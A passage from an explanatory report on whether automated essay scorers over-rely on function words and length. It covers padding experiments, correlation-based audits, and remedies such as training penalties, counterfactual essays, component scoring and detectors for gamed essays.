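| Add a second copy of the answer | 107 | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Add a sentence naming the skill being tested | 62 | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Add a sentence restating the scenario | 96 | 3.12 | +0.01 |
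| Add a stock sentence promising a respectful approach | 66 | 3.28 | +0.16 |
| Rewrite at a reading level of about grade 3 | 42 | 2.89 | −0.19 |
| Rewrite at a reading level of about grade 13 | 49 | 3.22 | +0.10 |

Length alone didn't raise scores. Restating the scenario made answers 77 per cent longer without changing the average score. Adding a second copy lowered the average, whereas doing so had raised scores in Ravindran and Choi's experiment.

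The main weakness Walsh and Ivan identify is that adding a stock sentence, which any student could memorise, raised the average score by 0.17 points. The sentence mentions a respectful approach, which is arguably relevant to the skills tested, but it adds nothing specific to the student's answer. They tried only one such sentence, so others could raise scores more.

They describe the effect of reading level as very small or negligible for differences of up to about six grades. But across the full range they tested, the average score rose by 0.33 points, nearly twice the effect of the stock sentence. Some of this increase may reflect lost content, because the simplest versions were also the shortest.

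A larger problem is that the scorer gives points to answers that don't address the question. When Walsh and Ivan paired answers with a different question about the same skill, the answers averaged 2.38 and kept about 65 per cent of their points above the minimum score of 1. With a question about a different skill, they averaged 1.69 and kept about 33 per cent. The scorer therefore seems to give considerable credit for general signs of a skill.

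The spelling test gives limited evidence about function words because it damages long content words far more often than short function words. The scorer barely reacted until more than 30 per cent of characters were wrong, and at 40 per cent the average score fell to 2.24. With a 30 per cent chance of altering each character, a two-letter word like "to" survives intact with probability $0.7^2 = 0.49$, while a 13-letter word like "collaboration" survives with probability $0.7^{13} \approx 0.01$. The language model can probably work out most of the damaged words, but a scorer that relied on short function words would also still have about half of them intact.

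These results come from one system, and both researchers work for the company that runs the test. The answers are also much shorter than most essays. Walsh and Ivan didn't have the same language model score the answers directly, without the regression, so the resistance to padding may come from the two-part design or from the language model's ability to recognise repetition.

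## How can the reliance be detected and reduced?

A testing programme can look for reliance on function words without opening up the network. It needs essays, human scores and the scorer's output. Its procedure has four steps, with the cheapest first:

1. Train a simple model to predict human scores from function-word counts alone.
2. Measure how closely the scorer's output follows those counts among essays with the same human score and length.
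3. Delete function words from one copy of each essay and matched content words from another, and compare the scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each language group.

### What function words predict on their own

The simple model can be a regression with one input per function word. The programme should train and test it on the same essays as the scorer, alongside a second regression that uses only essay length. Suppose length reaches a QWK of 0.60, function-word counts reach 0.62 and the scorer reaches 0.76. The counts then predict scores only slightly better than length does, and the scorer must also be using something else. If the counts reached 0.75, the scorer could be relying on little besides function words, but this wouldn't prove that it does.

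Function-word counts rise with essay length, so the programme should also run the regression using each word's share of the text. If the shares don't predict the score, the counts were probably just measuring length.

This step is only a screen. Hemenway and Wolfe give a similar warning about their own readable features, which match the conventions rubric poorly. They don't treat that mismatch as evidence that their scorers are invalid.

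### A formal measure of reliance

The second step can borrow a measure from spoken-English testing. Gao, Gales and Knill (2026), in *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers*, define a shortcut as a feature that the automated scores follow much more closely than the human scores do:

$$\rho(\hat{y}, z) \gg \rho(y, z)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the list of automated scores, $y$ the list of human scores for the same responses, and $z$ the feature, such as the number of function words in each response. The symbol $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. To calculate it, one ranks the $n$ responses on both lists and takes the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of each response:

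$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

In this invented example, 1 is the lowest rank.

| Essay | Function words | Scorer | Rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The scorer's ranks differ from the function-word ranks only for D and E, so the squared differences add up to 2 and $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. The squared differences between the rater's ranks and the function-word ranks add up to 8, so $\rho = 0.6$. The scorer's ranks correlate fairly well with the rater's ($\rho = 0.8$), but more strongly with the function-word ranks.

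Gao and colleagues applied the measure to length rather than function words, using recordings of English learners from an online practice site. They trained ModernBERT, a recent relative of BERT, to mark transcripts of the recordings, and compared it with Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose language model with no training on the task.

| Source of scores | Correlation with human scores | With word count | With number of different words |
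|---|---|---|---|
| Human examiners | | 0.659 | 0.680 |
| ModernBERT | 0.758 | 0.872 | 0.911 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.755 | 0.733 | 0.792 |

An audio marker showed the same pattern. Its scores correlated with speaking time at 0.705, compared with 0.450 for the human scores. Gao and colleagues conclude that both trained markers rely too much on length.

That conclusion is less secure than the gaps suggest, because human scores contain random variation that no marker can predict. Suppose a marker gives every response the average score that examiners would give to responses like it, which is what training on squared error aims for. Its errors are then unrelated to any feature of the text, and for ordinary correlations

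$$r(\hat{y}, z) = \frac{r(y, z)}{r(\hat{y}, y)}$$

The denominator is below 1, so this marker follows word count more closely than the examiners do, even though an extra word goes with the same average gain in points from both. For ModernBERT the formula gives $0.659/0.758 \approx 0.87$, almost exactly the observed 0.872. For the audio marker it gives 0.735, slightly more than the observed 0.705. (The published figures are rank correlations, so the comparison is approximate.)

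The two markers therefore seem to reward length about as much as expected from their training data. This may still be too much. Qwen agreed with the examiners equally well, though its scores tracked word count less closely, so that level of accuracy didn't require relying heavily on length. Candidates who know that longer answers score higher can also keep talking to raise their scores. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier attempt to trick an essay scorer, in which an essay that repeated the same paragraphs 37 times got the top score from the program and the bottom score from a human reader.

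A testing programme should therefore compare its scorer with the formula's result as well as with the raters. In the five-essay example, the formula gives $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$, which is still well below the scorer's 0.9.

### Holding score and length constant

Better essays may simply contain more function words, so the programme also needs to know whether the scorer follows the count among essays that the raters scored equally. A partial correlation estimates this:

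$$\rho_{\hat{y}z\cdot y} = \frac{\rho(\hat{y},z) - \rho(\hat{y},y)\,\rho(y,z)}{\sqrt{\big(1-\rho(\hat{y},y)^2\big)\big(1-\rho(y,z)^2\big)}}$$

For the five essays, this is $(0.9 - 0.48)/0.48 \approx 0.88$. A scorer that matched the formula in the last section would get about 0.56, so even here the result should be compared with that value rather than with zero.

*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) applies this adjustment to a speaking score based only on fluency-related features. Before the adjustment, the score correlated between 0.68 and 0.77 with all ten criteria that human raters judged, because speakers who did well on one criterion tended to do well on the others. With the overall human score held constant, its correlation with fluency was still +0.44, but its correlations with sophistication, purposefulness and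 logicality fell to −0.30, −0.21 and −0.17.

Essay length needs the same treatment, but the total number of function words follows length so closely that there may be little variation left to study. The share of function words is easier to work with. For each essay, let $L$ be its length and $P$ the percentage of its words that are function words. The programme can then fit

$$\hat{y} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 y + \beta_2 L + \beta_3 P$$

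If $\beta_3$ is 0.05 points, an essay with 58 per cent function words would typically score 0.2 points higher than one with 54 per cent, given the same length and human score.

Opposite effects of different words can cancel out in $\beta_3$, so the programme should also repeat the regression for individual words. But testing 370 words at the usual 5 per cent level would produce about 18 false alarms. The programme can guard against this by choosing suspicious words in one half of the essays and testing only those in the other half.

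### Confirming the result

Even a strong partial correlation doesn't show that function words cause the higher scores. Essays with more prepositions may also have longer noun phrases or better explanations, and the scorer could be responding to those. The third step therefore uses the matched deletions described earlier to check whether deleting function words instead of content words affects the scorer's scores more than the raters' scores.

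The last step repeats the analysis for each language group, since first language and dialect affect how people use function words. The TOEFL essays suit this because researchers already use them to train programs that identify a writer's first language. Small groups give imprecise results. With 100 essays, a true correlation of zero could easily be measured as anything from −0.2 to +0.2, while with 1,000 essays that range narrows to about ±0.06.

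### Six possible remedies

If the audit finds excess reliance, the programme can change what the scorer reads, how it learns or what happens to its scores.

| Remedy | Where the evidence comes from | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Remove stopwords from the input | Legal texts | Removes evidence of grammar |
| Penalise reliance during training | Spoken-English markers | Can lower agreement with human scores |
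| Train on counterfactual essays | Chest X-rays | People must write or check the altered essays |
| Add a measure of content similarity | Essay scorers | Leaves function words available to the scorer |
| Score separate components | An operational English test | Needs more features and human ratings |
| Send unusual essays to human raters | Essay scorers | Leaves the scorer's weighting unchanged |

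None of this evidence measures function-word reliance before and after the remedy. The programme would have to repeat its own audit, because a scorer's QWK can stay the same even when its reliance changes.

### Removing stopwords

Deleting every "to" from an essay before scoring prevents the scorer from giving credit for the word. This takes almost no work to implement. *Stop Removing Stopwords* provides the best recent evidence of its effects, although it uses US Supreme Court opinions rather than essays.

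The study trained a simple classifier on counts of words and short phrases to predict whether a decision was liberal or conservative and, in a second task, whether it rested on constitutional law. Removing stopwords lowered F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, by 0.001 to 0.017 across all twelve combinations of three standard stopword lists, two tasks and two phrase lengths. Every confidence interval included zero and the twelve tests overlapped heavily, so the study shows no benefit from removal but doesn't establish harm.

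Removing function words also changes the phrases around them. Without "and", "cruel and unusual punishment" becomes a three-word phrase that the classifier can count as a unit. But removing both "and" and "or" makes the Constitution's Privileges and Immunities Clause indistinguishable from its Privileges or Immunities Clause. On the liberal–conservative task, removing "and" alone raised F1 by 0.0019, while removing "or" lowered it by the same amount.

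The study also tried removing about 18,500 words one at a time and made a custom list of the 78 whose removal most clearly helped on that task. Their individual gains added up to 0.107, but removing all 78 together gained only 0.008, because many of the words affected the same borderline opinions. On new opinions the gain was 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. Testing function words one at a time in an essay scorer could exaggerate their combined effect in the same way.

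Removing the words on NLTK's stop-word list can delete errors that an essay scorer should count, a problem that doesn't arise with legal opinions. It turns "this is a on going debate" into "going debate" and "there are to many people" into "many people". A learner who left out every article would lose no marks for it. The scorer could also still reward length by counting the remaining words. Removal might suit a reading-comprehension test better, if the program keeps words such as "not" and "because".

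### Penalising reliance during training

Another option is to leave the words in the essay and penalize the scorer for depending on them. Ordinary training reduces only the difference between predicted and human scores. The penalty adds a second quantity to reduce, weighted by $\lambda$.

Gao and colleagues describe a 2017 method called Right for the Right Reasons, which penalises the gradient of the prediction with respect to an unwanted feature. Adapted to function words, it could look like this:

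$$\mathcal{L} = \text{MSE} + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t \in S_i}\left\|\frac{\partial \hat{y}_i}{\partial v_{i,t}}\right\|^2$$

Here $S_i$ is the set of positions of the function words in essay $i$, and $v_{i,t}$ is the word vector at position $t$. The penalty grows when small changes to those vectors would change the score. Gao and colleagues rejected this approach for length because the word count is not an input to their markers, so they have no gradient for it. Function words don't have this problem because each one enters the network as its own vector.

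The scorer could satisfy the penalty and still rely on function words. A word's gradient can be zero at the finished essay even though the word raised the score, as with the function that rises and then goes flat. Penalising IG attributions would partly fix this, but at 20 to 50 steps per essay it would make training many times slower, and the doubts about IG's baseline would apply here too. If the penalty works, it may make the scorer insensitive to wrong articles and prepositions, not just to common ones.

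Gao and colleagues instead penalised the correlation between the marker's output and the feature:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\rho(\hat{y}, y) + \lambda\,\rho(\hat{y}, z)$$

The first term rewards agreement with the human ranking, and the second penalises agreement with the ranking by word count. Ranks change in whole-number steps and have no useful gradient, so the researchers used a smooth approximation. By itself, training on ranks instead of squared error barely changed the correlation with the human scores (0.761 and 0.758).

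They then raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.30. ModernBERT's correlation with word count fell to the human level at about 0.13, and they describe its accuracy at that point as still competitive. The audio marker's correlation with speaking time reached the human level at about 0.17, with a moderate loss of accuracy. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy more sharply. The correlation with the number of different words fell along with the correlation with word count. The correlation with the speech recogniser's confidence, which the penalty didn't target, barely changed until $\lambda$ was high.

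This is encouraging, but the experiments measured correlations and didn't test whether padding a response still raised its mark. Matching the human correlation with word count may also be too strict a target, since under the formula, a well-trained marker's scores correlate with word count somewhat more than human scores do.

For essays, $z$ could be the share of function words or the frequency of "to". As written, the penalty pushes the correlation down without limit, so a word like "the", which already seems to lower scores in SkipFlow, would lower them further. Penalising the squared difference between $\rho(\hat{y}, z)$ and a chosen target would work whether the word raises or lowers scores. A rank-based scorer also produces only an order, so the programme would have to convert its output back to the rubric's scale.

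### Training on counterfactual essays

Training on pairs of essays that differ in little but the frequency of function words might also teach a scorer to ignore that frequency. "The cover of the book" and "the book's cover" mean the same, but the first has two more function words. If many pairs of essays differed only in phrasing like this and had the same score, crediting every "of" would increase the scorer's error. To teach the scorer that correct use matters, the training data could also pair an essay with a copy that has as many articles but uses them incorrectly, and give the copy the lower score that raters assign it.

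The evidence that this works comes from medical imaging. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) trained classifiers to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid, on data in which the view of the chest was a misleading clue. Adding copies of the images that showed a different view made the classifiers rely less on the view, and they detected effusion just as well. The study compared this with duplicating existing images and with altering them at random, keeping the amount of data equal. It also tested the classifiers on copies from a different image generator, to check that they hadn't just adapted to peculiarities of the first generator's images.

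An image generator can change the view without changing the illness, but it is harder to change an essay's function words without changing its quality. Replacing "of" phrases throughout an essay may make it clumsier or more concise, and a rater might reasonably change the score. People would therefore have to check at least a sample of the pairs of original and edited essays.

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) avoids retraining by making several edited versions of each input that vary the shortcut, then combining the model's predictions for them. A programme could do this even with a commercial language model whose weights it can't change. But it would have to know the shortcut in advance and trust the software that makes the edits, and scoring five versions of every essay would cost about five times as much.

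Results from automated scoring are mixed. Singla and colleagues write that adversarial training, which adds altered examples to the training data, has been ineffective for essay scorers. However, one of the two works they cite is about scoring the content of answers, and the other, *Out of Order*, tested general language tasks. The two-stage ASAP system learned to give shuffled essays very low scores, which suggests that training on altered essays can work when the alteration is easy to recognise.

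### Comparing content

Jeon and Strube tested a remedy directly on essays. As described earlier, it compares an essay's word frequencies with those of low-, middle- and high-scoring essays. For ASAP, the low and high groups were the bottom and top 20 per cent of scores.

The measure improved results with a pretrained language model, XLNet, as well as with the simpler recurrent network.

| Network | ASAP, QWK without | ASAP, QWK with | TOEFL, accuracy without | TOEFL, accuracy with |
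|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 0.766 | 0.772 | 64.0% | 66.9% |
| XLNet | 0.767 | 0.786 | 71.8% | 72.8% |

On ASAP, Jeon and Strube's gains came mainly on the two story prompts, 7 and 8. Their method did worse on reading-comprehension prompts 4 to 6 than an earlier method that compares character sequences, which may be better at detecting specific information from the passage.

Better agreement doesn't mean less reliance on surface features, and this measure may not reduce reliance on function words. It adds information without removing any, so the network can still use "to" and "of". It also gives common words more weight, as noted earlier. If "to" makes up 3 per cent of the words in high-scoring essays and 2 per cent of a new essay, it contributes $0.03 \times \ln(1.5) \approx 0.012$. "Censorship", at 0.3 and 0.2 per cent, contributes a tenth as much.

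Essay length may also become a factor again, because a short essay lacks more of the words that the comparison group used, and each missing word tends to increase the difference. Calculating the measure from content words only would exclude function words but would not correct for length.

### Scoring separate components

A testing programme can limit how much any one kind of evidence affects the total score, instead of correcting a single network. The Duolingo English Test, an online test that universities use for admissions, works this way. Duolingo (2025) lists four components for writing, with an example of an automated feature for each.

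| Component | Example feature |
|---|---|
| Content | Similarity in meaning between the question and the response |
| Discourse coherence | A rating from 0 to 6 by a language model trained on expert ratings |
| Lexis (vocabulary) | Share of words at an advanced level |
| Grammar | Average depth of the sentences' grammatical structure |

Huang and colleagues cite a 2026 report by Madnani and colleagues at Duolingo, which explains that a feature from a language model can affect the total only through its own component. If $C_k$ is the score for component $k$ and $w_k$ its weight, the total is

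$$S = \sum_k w_k C_k$$

Suppose the four weights are equal and a student gains one undeserved point for grammar by overusing "of". The total rises by only a quarter of a point, and anyone who looks at the components can see that the increase came from grammar.

This protection depends on keeping the components separate in practice. Stringing together "of" phrases makes a sentence's structure deeper, whether or not the phrases are useful. A language model that rates coherence could also respond to function words. Hemenway and Wolfe's separate scorers for expression and conventions largely depended on the same features, so different labels aren't enough by themselves. Huang and colleagues found a similar lack of separation inside language models.

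In Duolingo's evaluation of 2,460 test sessions, the automated writing scores correlated 0.85 with human ratings, and human ratings correlated 0.87 with one another. The company infers from this similarity that its scorers give each component the same weight as the raters do, but different weights can produce very similar totals when students who are good at one component tend to be good at the others. (Duolingo's *Scoring Guide for Teachers* (2026) describes the result as agreement "about 85% of the time", which appears to mistake a correlation for a percentage.) The correlation does show that a component-based scorer can agree with raters almost as well as they agree with each other. Building one requires designing features and collecting expert ratings for each component.

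### Sending unusual essays to human raters

Singla and colleagues built two detectors that pick out suspicious essays for people to score. They propose adding such detectors and leaving the scorer as it is.

One way to detect the reliance is to look for inserted words that sharply change a score regardless of the rest of the essay. Such words received about three times the attribution of ordinary words, so the researchers trained an LSTM to recognise the pattern of attributions. Its accuracy on inserted words it hadn't seen in training averaged 94.3 per cent across the three scorers and eight writing prompts. On prompt 2, with attributions from the BERT scorer, it was 90 per cent accurate, compared with 71 per cent for a detector that used BERT's internal vectors.

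Half of the essays in this test contained inserted words, a far higher share than in a real exam. The published figures for prompt 2 imply that the detector caught 99 per cent of the altered essays but also flagged about 19 per cent of the ordinary ones. If 100 essays out of 10,000 had inserted words, raters would have to read nearly 2,000 flagged essays to find 99 altered ones.

The other detector uses GPT-2 to measure how unexpected an essay's wording is, and flags essays that are far outside the normal range. On the three prompts with published results, it flagged at least 98 per cent of shuffled essays and all the nonsense essays from the BABEL generator. It flagged only 80 to 83 per cent of essays with some words swapped for similar ones.

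The researchers also ran a small pilot with a language-testing company, in which three experts and 20 test-takers tried to fool the company's scorer. The detectors did well on repetition, invented words, nonsense and inserted words, with an average F1 of 0.89. For bad grammar and partial repetition of the question, F1 was only 0.48, and the detectors missed almost half of those cases. Singla and colleagues point out that bad grammar can reflect limited English rather than a trick, and that repeating part of the question is often legitimate.

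Duolingo's system instead gives very low scores to answers that are off topic, mostly repetition or nearly meaningless. This is cheaper than human scoring, but a mistaken flag does more harm if no person reviews it.

Both kinds of detector catch odd essays but don't change the scorer's weighting. If an honest student's essay gains or loses half a point because of how often she writes "to", neither detector would flag it, because the essay isn't unusual. A programme can find such errors only if people also score a random sample of the essays that the detectors pass. Those scores would also provide the human scores needed for the audit.
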